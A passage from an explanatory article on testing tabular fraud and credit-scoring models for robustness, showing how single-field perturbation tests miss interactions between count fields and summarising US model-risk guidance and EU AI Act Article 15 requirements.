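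An average over ten payments can hide a large effect on one of them. If one score moved by 0.26 and the other nine didn't move, the average would be 0.026. The test also says nothing about combinations. The altered payment in the example has a high Count_1 but an ordinary Count_2. A tree-based model can fit such payments by learning that a high Count_1 is harmless *when Count_2 is low*. The next table shows how this might look, with invented scores for the retrained model:

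| Count_1 | Count_2 | Fraud score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4,161 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4,161 | 0.02 |
| 4,161 | 4,161 | 0.69 |

This model would pass the test on Count_1 and the same test on Count_2. Retraining would have increased the number of changes needed to flip its output from one to two. If the same program calculates all the counts, one fault could still raise both Count_1 and Count_2.

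Checking 1,000 new payments for this would take about a minute at 10,000 evaluations a second. The data has eight other count fields, so eight pairs include Count_1. With nine alternative values per field, each payment has 648 combinations to test.

### What regulators expect

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk in 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It advised banks to check how small changes in a model's inputs affect its output. It also recommended changing several inputs at once, where appropriate, because this can reveal unexpected interactions. It didn't specify how many inputs to change or what flip rate would be acceptable. Agencies can replace such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version is in force.

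The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use, as *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* notes. The category covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, have measures against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

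A change to the law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 15 doesn't set a change budget or a maximum flip rate, so a lender would have to justify its own choices. For example, it could address faults by testing failures of its data sources, and attacks by searching over changes to the fields that applicants control.
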